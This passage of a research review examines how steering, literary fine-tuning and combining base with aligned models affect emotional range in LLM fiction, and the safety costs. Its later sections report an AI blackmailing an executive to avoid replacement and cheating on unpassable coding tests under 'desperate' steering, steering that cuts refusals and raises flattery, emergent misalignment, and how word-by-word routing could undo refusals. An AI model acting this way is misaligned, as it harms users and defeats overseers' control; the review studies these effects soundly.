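Steering clearly produces negative emotions that readers notice, but it does not increase surprise, one of the two emotion families that OLMo's fiction lost. The text became harder to understand beyond a strength of about 0.15, so the usable effect is smaller than the last column shows. The model was an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, chosen because it responded better to steering than the standard version, so an ordinary assistant may respond less.

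Readers often saw several negative emotions together. For example, text steered towards anger also seemed to express more disgust and sadness. A single label doesn't capture this combination, but it isn't mixed emotion, since all the feelings are negative. The study's automatic classifier mostly registered one emotion at a time, and its anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, partly because it classified anger as disgust. A developer who used that classifier to select angry candidates would discard many of them.

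Sun and colleagues steered the same two models that Kim and Khalid trained, but along valence and arousal instead of separate emotions. At the greatest steering strength, Llama's valence rose by 0.75 or fell by 0.73 on a scale from 1 to 5, and its arousal rose by 0.50. That rise takes average arousal from about 0.15 to 0.40 on the scale from −1 to 1, whereas the most aroused candidates in the higher-temperature Llama pool reached only about 0.15. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and regressors, though both regressors were trained on EmoBank, but it suggests that the model can produce more arousal than sampling brings out.

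Much of that extra arousal may come from damaged text. In refusal tests at the same steering strength, 29% to 71% of arousal-steered outputs had broken down. At less than half that strength, fewer than 2% had, and the score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell only from 62.7% to 60.9%. A developer could therefore generate candidates with moderate steering, remove the broken ones, and train the unsteered model to prefer the rest, though neither study tried this. The candidates would also need a safety check, because raising arousal made Llama refuse fewer harmful requests.

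Other work reports even stronger control. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adjusted the components that drive emotional expression and got the requested emotion in 99.65% of cases, more than with prompting or ordinary steering. That figure does not measure intensity. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) uses an adjustable scale to control intensity as well as the type of emotion.

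Mixed emotion is also hard to produce by steering. Adding the directions for joy and sadness could largely cancel them, because positive and negative emotions lie on opposite sides of a rough circle in Sun and colleagues' analysis. By Llama's own ratings of valence and arousal, joy is at (0.90, 0.87) and sadness at (−0.80, −0.60), which sum to (0.10, 0.27), close to neutral. The directions also contain information beyond valence and arousal, which might survive the addition. Alternating between the two directions from sentence to sentence might work better, but could produce a change of feeling instead of a mixture.

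### Emotional and literary text

Human writing already contains the furious and grief-stricken passages that models rarely produce. Kim and Khalid suggest collecting strongly emotional text from social media or literature, though they would try better sampling first because it takes fewer resources. Literary fiction is a natural choice because it also differs from what models write by default. Li and colleagues conclude that post-training leaves a model's fiction closer to ordinary amateur stories than to professional literary work, and the *New Yorker* stories had the endings with the most conflict and surprise of their three collections.

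There is little direct evidence on training with emotional targets. Kim fine-tuned Llama on EmoBank's own sentences with their ratings, and the average distance from the target was 0.131, barely better than the 0.138 from a plain prompt. But most of those sentences are nearly neutral, so the experiment barely tested training on strong emotion. Sahler and Jentzsch used 96 human-written examples that were openly emotional, and the fine-tuned model scored about the same as one that was simply prompted. Neither experiment used long passages, where mixed emotion is more common.

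Fine-tuning on novels may lead a model to reproduce memorised text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on books, reproduced substantial passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me* word for word when given a plot summary. The ordinary aligned model followed the events of other books in its own words. A fine-tuned model's expression of grief might therefore be a memorised passage, which an emotion classifier would still score highly. Tests of emotional range after such training should check for copied text and use plots that do not come from published books.

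Training on literary text may also weaken instruction-following. In Samuel and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on Reddit stories followed far fewer instructions than the aligned model. Adding ordinary assistant tasks to the literary text might limit the damage, but studies would have to measure instruction-following alongside emotion. None of this work shows whether a model trained on literature writes more bittersweet scenes.

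### Summaries that turn neutral

A summary has a clearer emotional target than a story, because it should reflect the feeling of the source. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026), Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They scored the sentiment of the summaries with a classifier and report that reinforcement learning reduced the variance of the scores across the dataset by 30% to 40% compared with SFT. In an earlier paper, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), they found a loss relative to the source texts in all eight languages they tested.

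They think the KL penalty, which here measures distance from the SFT checkpoint, suppresses emotional words because these are less frequent. To counter this, they multiply the penalty by 1 − γ for words that carry sentiment, so with γ = 0.3 an emotional word incurs 70% of the usual penalty. ROUGE-L in the table measures overlap with a reference summary.

| Training | Penalty β | Sentiment variance | ROUGE-L |
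|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 0.210 | 35.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.05 | 0.184 | 36.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.10 | 0.121 | 36.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.20 | 0.073 | 37.1 |
| Relaxed penalty, γ = 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.158 | 36.5 |
| Relaxed penalty, γ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.167 | 36.3 |

The explanation does not fit the training objective. In the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, the reward enters only through the factor exp(r/β), which approaches 1 as β grows, so the model returns to the SFT checkpoint. A very strong penalty should therefore bring the variance back to the checkpoint's 0.210, whatever the reward favours. Instead, the variance fell to 0.073 at the strongest setting. The researchers' DPO models show the same pattern, with variance falling from 0.168 to 0.141 as β rose from 0.1 to 0.5. The measurements may be right, but the KL penalty as the researchers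 define it cannot easily account for them. A reward model that prefers neutral wording would be a more ordinary cause, though it would not explain the effect of β either.

The attribution analysis does not support the argument either. Krasitskii and colleagues state that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative influence on emotional words. In their table, however, the positive and negative shares add up to 1 separately for the penalty, the reward and another part of the algorithm. The 82% is therefore the negative share of the penalty's own influence, not a measure of how large that influence is compared with the other two. The earlier paper divides the total suppression among the three and attributes 62% of it to the penalty.

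The relaxed penalty raised the variance, but the reported reduction in drift, 18.2% to 21.7%, does not follow directly from these figures. Reinforcement learning lowered the variance by 0.089, and the two relaxed versions restored 0.037 and 0.046, or 42% and 52% of what was lost. Dividing by the SFT model's variance instead gives 17.6% and 21.9%, which are close to the published numbers but not equal to them. Reducing β to 0.05 for every word is a simpler remedy, and it preserved more variance (0.184) than either relaxed version, at almost the same ROUGE-L as the stronger one.

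Three annotators also compared 50 pairs of summaries. On average, they rated expressiveness at 3.4 after SFT, 2.1 after reinforcement learning and 2.9 with the relaxed penalty. This small test supports the claim that emotion was lost and partly came back, whatever the cause.

Neither paper tested instruction-following beyond the summaries. Sentiment variance also does not show whether the summaries preserved mixed feelings, because a summary that includes two opposed opinions and one that omits both can each score in the middle.

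## Combining an aligned model with its base model

Training a model to express a missing emotion requires examples of that emotion. A developer who still has the base model may not need to collect them, because some base models write plenty of conflict and surprise without being asked to. Methods that combine the two models assume that the base model has the missing emotional range and that the aligned model can gain it without the base model's faults, such as rambling, ignoring requests or complying with harmful ones.

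### What base models do better

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four aligned versions of it on tasks that reward unpredictability. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned models strongly favoured 7, while the base model's answers were spread much more evenly. The models also played rock paper scissors against a program with access to their probabilities for each move. Per 100 rounds, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more than it won, while Meta's own aligned version lost 50 more than it won.

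The researchers also held small poetry contests on four topics: coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. In each contest, people compared pairs of four-line poems by the base model and two aligned models. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, but never the most pleasant one, and readers preferred its poem on only one topic. Across the poems, readers' preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). This fits the idea that preference data pushes models towards pleasant text.

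Of the qualities judged in the contests, pleasantness is the closest to emotion, though a sad poem can be pleasant to read. The base model's poem about coffee says "neurotransmitters go insane", while one of the aligned models calls coffee "a soothing friend". Each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons per contest, so the rankings are rough. West and Potts also kept sampling until they had enough poems of the right length, so the base model's failed attempts at a four-line poem did not count against it.

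### Four ways to combine two models

Suppose an aligned model and its base model both continue the sentence "She read his apology and felt". The base model sometimes switches to unrelated web text, such as a menu or a link.

| Next word, in per cent | Base | Aligned | Average | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relieved | 20 | 80 | 50 | 58 |
| sad | 15 | 12 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| angry | 40 | 6 | 23 | 22.5 |
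| betrayed | 15 | 2 | 8.5 | 0 |
| stray web text | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Averaging the two models' probabilities nearly quadruples the aligned model's share of anger, but it also keeps half of the base model's probability of producing web text. At a 5% chance per word, web text would probably ruin a story within a few dozen words.

Switching leaves both distributions unchanged and picks one model to write each word. The result for this word is either the first column or the second, and the rule for choosing the model determines which.

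Guiding keeps only the words that the aligned model finds reasonably likely, then lets the base model reweight them. The table keeps the aligned model's top 95% ("relieved", "sad" and "angry") and scores each remaining word by

score = (1 − w) log p_aligned + w log p_base

where w is the weight on the base model, here 0.5. The software then converts the scores back into probabilities. Anger rises almost as much as with averaging, and the web text disappears. But so does "betrayed", because the aligned model gave it only 2%.

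The fourth method interpolates the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, to produce one new model:

θ = (1 − s) θ_base + s θ_aligned

The table has no column for this because the new model's probabilities cannot be calculated from the two models' probabilities alone. The result would be the same as guiding without the cutoff only if the two models were identical except for their last layer.

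Guiding has a theoretical advantage over a higher temperature. Applied to whole answers, without the cutoff, it turns the earlier formula for a sharpened and tilted model into

π_w(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(w + (1 − w)γ) · exp((1 − w) r_true(x, y)/β)

As w rises to 1, the sharpening and the tilt both disappear, leaving only the base model. In the earlier farewell-letter example, post-training cut the negative share from 20% to 2%. Guiding raises it to 7% at w = 0.5, and a larger w brings it closer to 20%. The exponent on the base probability never drops below 1, so garbled letters cannot become more common than they are in the base model. A temperature high enough to cancel the tilt can make them more common. This analysis applies to whole letters, but the actual method works one token at a time.

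### Guided decoding and interpolated weights

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call the guiding method conformative decoding. They tested it on five aligned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 53 writing prompts and 50 stories per prompt. Each story began with the first 20 tokens of a human-written one, to indicate the task to the base model. With the aligned and base models weighted equally, four of the five models wrote significantly more varied stories with no loss of quality. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no gain in variety among stories for the same prompt, and its wording became less varied.

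The researchers describe the gains as modest and attribute this to the cutoff. Applying the base model before the cutoff increased diversity more but often produced poor text. The researchers measured diversity in wording and meaning, not emotion. The cutoff could seriously limit emotional diversity, because it excludes words that post-training has made very unlikely, however probable they are under the base model.

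Recent work on combining weights suggests that it matters which layers change. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) compared ordinary interpolation with a method that returns one block of layers to its base weights and leaves the rest aligned. They chose the block using a test that takes little compute, in which the model picks a random digit or letter from a given range. With the best block restored, the model had to spread its answers widely without often breaking the rules. That block had six layers in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 in Qwen2.5 7B and 11 in Gemma 2 9B.

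On poems, stories and jokes, restoring layers raised diversity of meaning by 42.5% on average and lowered quality by 2.1%. Interpolating all the weights raised diversity by 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%. Quality is the sum of ten scores out of 20 from a judging model. The table shows the Llama results.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Poems: diversity | Poems: quality | Stories: diversity | Stories: quality |
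|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.144 | 79.0 | 0.274 | 93.4 |
| Interpolated weights | 0.153 | 75.9 | 0.297 | 87.8 |
| Restored layers | 0.240 | 75.4 | 0.366 | 90.8 |

The averages are uncertain because the published diversity scores for Qwen are identical for poems and stories under all three methods, which is probably a copying error. The interpolated Llama model was also 85% base model according to the paper's formula, which is odd because it writes so much like the aligned model. The formula may have the two weights reversed.

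The sample stories suggest that the subjects changed more than the mood. When asked to "Write a story", the aligned Llama model began all three of its stories with a curious village girl called Luna. With restored layers, it began one with a mysterious stranger, one with a sea captain and one with a village girl called Emily. Two of these three stories open in "a warm orange glow", and none of the excerpts contains a quarrel. The judge scored emotional complexity, but the study reports only the total score.

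*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* uses weight arithmetic to restore instruction-following after extra training on creative writing. It subtracts the original base weights from the aligned weights, multiplies the difference by a factor s, and adds the result to the weights of the newly trained base model. Without the extra training, this would be the same as interpolation. Training on fiction can teach the base model to express emotions it rarely expressed before.

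### Switching models word by word

The most thoroughly tested method is switching between the base and aligned models. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) first compares the two. On open-ended requests from real chatbot users, the base version of Llama 3 8B gave an average of 8.13 distinct answers out of ten, and the aligned version gave 2.58. But a reward model gave the base model's answers an average score of only 1.28, compared with 7.62 for the aligned model's.

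Their method, BACo, has a router, a simple rule that decides which model writes the next word. The best version applies two tests in order:

1. If the next token is likely to be punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes it.
2. Otherwise, the router looks at the probability of the base model's most likely token. If it is below a threshold, the base model writes the next word, and if not, the aligned model does.

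When even the base model's most likely word has a low probability, many continuations are plausible, so using the base model adds variety. In the apology example, its most likely word was "angry", at 40%. With a threshold of 0.5, the base model would write the word, and the chance of "angry" would be 40%. With a threshold of 0.3, the aligned model would write it, and the chance would be 6%. At a threshold of 0, the aligned model writes every word, and at a threshold of 1, the base model writes nearly all of them.

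The rule uses the base model where its next-word prediction is uncertain, regardless of emotion or how much the two models' predictions differ. This can remove the emotion a scene calls for. If a scene builds towards a furious outburst and the base model gives "angry" a 90% probability as the next word, the router uses the aligned model for that word, and the aligned model may produce "relieved" instead.

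Three further rules prevent breakdowns. The aligned model always writes the first token. The router can switch models only between words, because a word may consist of several tokens. Otherwise the base model might write "heart" as the start of "heartbroken", and the aligned model might finish it as "heartwarming". The text can end only when an end marker is the aligned model's most likely next token.

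Each method has a setting, such as the threshold or the temperature, that trades quality for diversity. Varying this setting traces a curve on a plot of quality against diversity. Wang and colleagues measured the area under this curve (coverage) and each method's share of the frontier, the best trade-offs that any method achieved. They averaged the results over 11 measures of diversity and two of quality. BACo's coverage was 0.403, compared with 0.186 for the aligned model at varying temperatures. BACo supplied 40.5% of the frontier for diversity of meaning, but a smaller share than the aligned model did for diversity of wording.

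The paper reports an overall 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality. A router that chose between the models at random achieved 19.0%, so most of the gain comes from simply mixing them. The careful routing rules matter more for meaning, as the results on short open-ended requests show.

| How the router chooses | Coverage (meaning) | Share of frontier, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.409 | 17.0 |
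| By asking another language model | 0.254 | 0.6 |
| By threshold | 0.397 | 8.5 |
| By threshold, with punctuation left to the aligned model | 0.452 | 31.3 |

Choosing between the two models at random is almost the same as averaging their probabilities, since a coin toss between two distributions gives their average. The random router did fairly well, although it contributed no points to the frontier on semantic entropy, one of the stricter measures of meaning. A baseline that merged the two distributions at every step contributed no points on any measure, but it had only one setting, while the random router could be set to choose the base model more or less often.

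A base model was essential. When the researchers combined two aligned models instead, coverage across all measures fell from 0.474 to 0.014.

### Human ratings and instruction-following

Four computer science students compared BACo with the aligned model on 20 short requests and 20 requests from real chatbot users. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 and chose the more varied of two groups of three answers.

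| | Short requests: aligned | Short requests: BACo | User requests: aligned | User requests: BACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 2.83 | 4.04 | 3.44 | 3.83 |
| More varied overall, in per cent | 21.0 | 79.0 | 36.1 | 63.9 |
| More varied in content, in per cent | 22.9 | 77.1 | 41.6 | 58.4 |

The ratings show that BACo beats an aligned model run at too high a temperature, not that people prefer it to the aligned model at its usual setting. Annotators rated BACo higher in quality even though the aligned model had scored slightly higher on the automatic measure. But the researchers had adjusted both systems to get similar automatic scores, which in the published example meant running the aligned model at a temperature of 1.45. Two of its three answers in that example end in gibberish. The researchers also told annotators that if one group of answers was too garbled to judge, they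 should choose the other as more varied.

In that example, a 74-year-old woman in Corfu requests an email asking her boyfriend in Munich to visit more often. BACo's three emails have different openings, names and plans, and in one she admits to feeling lonely. But in all six emails, from both systems, she coaxes him with sunsets, food and compliments. She never sounds hurt or impatient that he visits so rarely, though some people writing real letters surely would.

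Wang and colleagues also tested instruction-following with IFEval. At the same accuracy, BACo's answers were more varied than the aligned model's. The results are curves that show a better trade-off between accuracy and diversity, but not how much accuracy a user would lose at a threshold that suits fiction. BACo solved about 90% of school mathematics problems at least once in ten attempts, a lenient standard.

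### Emotional arcs in stories

BACo's story test is more relevant here because it measures arousal. The models received the title and opening of a film synopsis, up to the first turning point, and wrote the rest. A language model then rated the arousal of sentences at regular intervals, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the ratings. They defined arousal diversity as the average KL divergence between pairs of curves from ten continuations. At comparable quality, BACo's stories had clearly higher arousal diversity than the aligned model's, and their turning points varied more in position.

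This is narrow evidence about emotion. KL divergence compares distributions, so each curve presumably has to be rescaled until its values add up to 1. If so, the score would reflect when a story is more or less intense, but not how intense it is overall. Two stories with constant arousals of 2 and 8 would have identical curves after rescaling, while two with arousals of 2, 2, 4, 8 and 8, 4, 2, 2 would have a divergence of 0.61.

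It also doesn't show which emotions came back. A story that ends in a brawl and one that ends in a wedding dance can have the same arousal curve. Sadness is fairly low in arousal, so a low-arousal ending could be sad or contented. Mixed emotions have no particular level of arousal. Rating the valence of the same sentences would have distinguished the brawl from the dance, and asking the judge to rate positive and negative feeling separately could have detected bittersweet scenes.

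This test measures quality by perplexity under the aligned model, or how predictable the text is to that model. This penalises gibberish, but also any ending that the aligned model would not have written, and a conventional, consoling ending would score well. The human annotators did not read the stories, because Wang and colleagues considered them too long to compare in groups.

The base model's share of the writing also shrinks as a text goes on, both in stories and in the other tasks. A story may therefore begin unusually and still end much as the aligned model would have ended it. The opposite pattern would do more for emotional range, because much of the sameness is in how stories end.

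On the standard measures of diversity, BACo's weakest task was stories, where it supplied 20.3% of the frontier, compared with 44.4% for the aligned model and 27.2% for the base model. Sahu and colleagues later ran the method on the same collection with four other pairs of models. By one measure of semantic diversity, BACo's stories were more varied than the aligned model's for two pairs but less varied for Llama 3.1 8B (0.255 against 0.309) and Qwen3 8B (0.265 against 0.399). A different threshold might have given better results.

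BACo was more successful as a source of training data. CreativeInstruct, the marker-based model, was trained on 12,000 texts in which the markers surrounded the base model's words. The Llama version scored 0.458 for diversity, well above both BACo and the aligned model. The study did not measure emotion.

### How much of the base model to use

Giving the base model more weight does not always bring the emotional mix closer to human writing, because OLMo's base model wrote more than twice the human share of conflict in its *New Yorker* continuations. The simplest combination, pooling finished stories from both models, shows this problem, and its emotional mix can be calculated from the shares that Li and colleagues published.

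For the *New Yorker* stories, the pool would match the human share of conflict if 32% of its sentences came from the base model. The rest of the mix would also be closer to that of the human endings, and the total variation distance from them would fall to about 6 percentage points, compared with 21 for the final aligned model and 38 for the base model.

The same method fails on the other two collections. The table shows the share of base-model sentences that brings conflict closest to the human level, and how many percentage points the other two families are from the human level at that share.

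| Collection | Base-model share, in per cent | Conflict | Surprise and curiosity | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 32 | 0 | −1.9 | +6.3 |
| Tell Me a Story | 84 | 0 | +14.5 | −5.6 |
| StoryStar | 100 | −0.2 | +10.4 | −4.3 |

In amateur and workshop fiction, restoring conflict this way would add far too much surprise, which the aligned model already wrote at nearly the human rate. Using a single proportion for all fiction would therefore be a mistake.

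The assumption that the base model retains the missing emotional range holds for conflict, but not for every emotion. In the *New Yorker* continuations, both models wrote less warmth than the human authors, so no pool of the two can reach the human level. The base model also wrote far less sadness than the final model, so adding its stories makes the pool less sad.

Pooling also leaves each story unchanged, so about a third of the sentences would come from stories full of conflict and the rest from stories with very little. Switching between the models within a story could spread the conflict more evenly, but its effect on these shares is unknown because the aligned model's output depends on what the base model has just written. It might follow an insult with another insult or with an apology.

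A developer should therefore generate endings at several thresholds, label the emotions in each ending, and choose the threshold whose mix of emotions is closest to that of human endings for the same kind of story. The developer should then confirm the choice on a second set of stories, because the best of several thresholds will look better than it is on the stories used to pick it. People should also read the endings to check for mixed emotion.

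### Safety of combined models

A base model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. In the comparison by Samuel and colleagues, the base version of Qwen3-4B fulfilled about ten times as many of them as the aligned version did. Wang and colleagues warn that their method could amplify harmful content, and they recommend separate content filtering. West and Potts also stress that they do not want untested base models released to the general public.

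There is little direct evidence about how often combined models refuse, since these studies concentrated on quality and diversity. The way the methods work suggests that their refusal rates would differ. Suppose an aligned model would refuse a request with "I can't help with that". Under BACo, the aligned model always writes the first token, which here is "I". Many words can follow "I", so the probability of the base model's most likely next word may fall below the threshold. The base model then writes the second word, which could easily be "think" or "would". The base model writes the most near the start of an answer, where refusals normally begin.

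Conformative decoding should be safer in this respect. If the aligned model gives "can't" a probability of 96%, no other word passes the cutoff and the base model has no influence. The cutoff that keeps out rare emotions would therefore also protect a firm refusal. Restored layers and interpolated weights have no such cutoff, so a developer would have to measure refusals for each new combination.

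A filter on the finished text would catch some failures, but fiction is harder to filter. The filter would have to allow a character's threats and contempt, which the method is partly meant to restore, while blocking usable instructions for harming someone. Developers could instead use the base model only during training, as Samuel and colleagues did, which would let them remove unsafe text before the finished model learns from it.

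### Early endings, running cost and access

Switching sometimes cuts an answer short. In one set of ten jokes, BACo's fourth answer was just "Here's one for ya." The router had switched models after "ya", and the new model could not continue. High thresholds make this more likely. For a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the aligned model wrote 146 tokens, ending with memories the girl would cherish forever. At a threshold of 0.9, the story stopped after 45 tokens, when the girl and the dog had reached the park. This removed the sentimental ending but added no other emotion.

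Running two models also takes more time and memory. On the same hardware, BACo took 22.9 seconds per answer and 29.2 GiB of memory, compared with 9.8 seconds and 15.1 GiB for the aligned model alone. It was still much faster than repeatedly asking the aligned model for a new answer in the same conversation, which took 90.5 seconds per answer. Interpolating weights or restoring layers adds no time or memory when generating answers, because the result is a single model of the original size.

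All these methods need the base model's weights, which leading commercial developers seldom release. Most users of commercial assistants can therefore only approximate a base model's variety through prompts such as verbalized sampling. Some open models, including Qwen3 32B, also lack a public base version, so Sahu and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on text from the older Qwen2.5 32B base and aligned models. Qwen3's stories became more varied in meaning but scored lower for coherence, fluency and relevance.

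## Negative emotion and harmful behaviour

Using a base model can help an aligned model express anger, but it can also weaken the aligned model's refusals. Other remedies raise a similar but milder concern, because a model that writes more contempt might also show more contempt to users. Whether a model that does one also does the other depends partly on what counts as expressing an emotion.

A model depicts an emotion when it writes a character or speaker who feels it. It voices the emotion when it presents the feeling as its own, as in "I'm sick of your questions". It acts on the emotion when it insults the user, withholds help or gives harmful advice. Emotional language is neither necessary for harmful conduct, since a model can calmly recommend a dangerous dose, nor enough to make a response harmful, as with a furious monologue in a play.

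### A eulogy, a narrator and a poem

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to write a eulogy for her father, who gambled away the family's savings, and says she does not forgive him. The speech will be in the first person, but the bitterness is hers, so the assistant can write "He never missed a race, and he never came to a school play" without expressing feelings of its own. The main risk is that the model will invent details. Relatives will hear the speech, and if the model adds an affair for effect, it falsely accuses a real man. Adding forgiveness would make the eulogy gentler, but it would no longer be what she wanted to say.

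Despair is harder to recognise as a depiction when the narrator speaks in the first person. The assistant could write "I can't think of a reason to get up tomorrow" to voice its own despair, and only the request shows that the words belong to a character. The story can end without hope and still be harmless. It becomes harmful if the narrator urges readers to give up too, or describes a method of suicide in usable detail, because readers can act on such a passage even when it is fiction.

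The hardest case is a user who writes that her husband left in March, that she barely sleeps, and that she wants a poem about it with no consolation. She is both the poem's reader and its subject. The assistant can describe the cold half of the bed without offering comfort, then ask her, outside the poem, how she is getting through the nights. Telling her in the poem that nobody will ever love her again would be different, because she could easily take it as a judgment on her life. If she mentions wanting to die, the assistant should respond to that before writing any poem.

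### Two arguments

The case for separating emotional writing from conduct has three steps:

1. Depicting an emotion is not in itself harmful.
2. A model can tell from the context whose emotion it is writing.
3. Training can therefore make its characters angrier without making it treat users worse.

The first step is true of most writing, with exceptions such as usable instructions. The third step does not follow from the second, because training can change a model's behaviour even in contexts that the model can clearly tell apart.

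The opposing argument also has three steps:

1. A model uses the same internal representations for a character's emotions and for the assistant's.
2. Those representations affect the assistant's conduct.
3. Training on angrier writing strengthens them everywhere, and not only in fiction.

The loss of emotional range offers some indirect support for this argument. Preference tuning, which makes the assistant more agreeable, also made OLMo worse at playing immoral characters. Making a model better at playing such characters might therefore also make its own conduct worse. But this is only an analogy, since the effect does not have to work in reverse.

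### Steering Claude towards desperation

The best evidence for the first two steps of the opposing argument comes from Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, and the researchers used these stories to derive a steering direction. The model used much the same directions for fictional characters, users and the assistant, although it kept the current speaker's emotion separate from the other speaker's.

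They then tested whether these directions affect behaviour. In one scenario, the model is a company's email assistant. It learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The table shows how often an early version of the model used blackmail, with every intervention at the same strength.

| Steering | Blackmail, in per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 |
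| Away from "desperate" | 0 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 |

Steering towards "sad" lowered the blackmail rate, as did steering towards "happy", so unpleasant emotion in general did not have this effect. Steering towards anger raised the rate at low strength. At high strength it lowered the rate, but partly because the assistant exposed the affair to the whole company instead. The results therefore give some reason to watch a model that expresses more desperation, but no reason to expect misconduct from one that expresses more sadness.

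The model's tone was also a poor guide to its behaviour. On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered away from the "desperate" direction and about 70% of the time when steered towards it. In one example, its text showed no clear sign of desperation while it cheated. By contrast, the "angry" direction was active when the model refused to help make a gambling game more addictive for young, low-income players.

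These experiments do not establish the third step. The researchers steered the model throughout the task, including during its reasoning, whereas asking a model to write a desperate character involves no such steering. They also found that the directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, rather than a lasting mood. Writing a desperate character should therefore have little effect on how the model handles an unrelated task afterwards, though training on many such characters might have a larger one.

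Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the model's activations just before a reply, with and without post-training. Post-training made directions such as "gloomy", "brooding" and "sad" more active, and "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" less active. This resembles the change in OLMo's stories, which lost conflict but not sadness, although the OLMo study measured fiction rather than activations in an assistant.

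### Arousal and refusals

Sun and colleagues found that steering along valence and arousal changed the emotion in generated text, and they also measured its effect on refusals. They used harmful requests from HarmBench and two tests of needless refusal, OKTest and XSTest, which include harmless questions that sound dangerous. Raising arousal reduced Llama 3.1 8B's refusals on HarmBench from 86.5% to 59.5%, while lowering it increased them to 93.5%. At the greatest strength, lowering arousal also increased refusals from 20% to 86% on OKTest and from 8% to 86% on XSTest, although many outputs at that strength were broken. Qwen3-14B's refusals on HarmBench fell from 89.5% to 67.0% with hardly any broken text, so damage to the output does not explain the whole effect.

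Arousal affected flattery too. On a set of political questions where the user stated an opinion, Llama's answer matched that opinion in 78% of cases without steering, 84% with more arousal and 61% with less. Valence had less consistent effects, but on XSTest, steering towards unpleasant emotion raised refusals from 8% to 55%.

The researchers attribute these results largely to vocabulary. About 77% of Llama's refusals contain "I can't", and its internal representations of typical refusal words lie on the calm, unpleasant side of the emotional space. Words that often begin a helpful answer, such as "Here" and "Yes", lie on the more pleasant side. Steering towards sadness could therefore make "can't" more likely whether or not the request is dangerous. Steering towards anger combines unpleasantness with high arousal, so its effect on refusals is harder to predict.

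This suggests that steering can change the assistant's behaviour without making it hostile. It also means researchers should measure harmful compliance and needless refusal together, because a remedy could reduce one by increasing the other.

### Training on harmful acts

The third step of the opposing argument resembles emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated tasks. The best-known example comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026). After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o sometimes gave violent or malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Models trained this way typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone can miss the problem. Other models, trained to comply with such requests,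 did so but did not show the same broad misbehaviour.

Training on false advice can have the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of GPT-4o, used 6,000 requests in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on incorrect answers caused significant misalignment in every field, and slightly more when the errors were subtle. Subtly bad advice contains no anger or despair, so the effect doesn't require emotional language.

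How far it spreads depends heavily on the model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, abuse and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. Their score for each kind is

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

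If the rate of abusive answers rises from 20% to 60%, for example, Δ is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The average Δ was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B. It was only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, perhaps because the training method altered less of that model. Gemma 4 became clearly more deceptive (0.425) despite its low average. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

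### Training on dark prose

Stories about terrible people resemble the proposed remedies more than bad medical advice does. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing such stories in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They identified internal features that cause misaligned answers, then searched a million web documents for text that strongly activates them. The results included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. They selected documents for misaligned content, removed web clutter, matched each document with a suitable prompt, and fine-tuned models on the results. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents.

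The table gives the results for Gemma 3 27B. Each rate comes from 240 answers to eight open-ended questions, and the ranges cover different training settings or subjects.

| Training data | Misaligned, in per cent | Incoherent, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 0 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Subtly harmful advice | 25.4–35.0 | 3.8–7.1 |
| Model-written answers inspired by the documents | 2.1–10.4 | 4.6–9.6 |
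| The human-written documents | 0.8–4.6 | 4.2–34.6 |

The human-written documents caused little misalignment, and the highest rate came from a model that was incoherent about a third of the time. The model-written answers caused more, though still much less than harmful advice did. At the same setting, the misalignment rate was 10.4% for answers inspired by the selected documents and 4.0% for similar answers inspired by random documents, so the dark content explains part of the effect. Vetter and colleagues do not know whether the rest comes from the question-and-answer format or from the way models phrase things.

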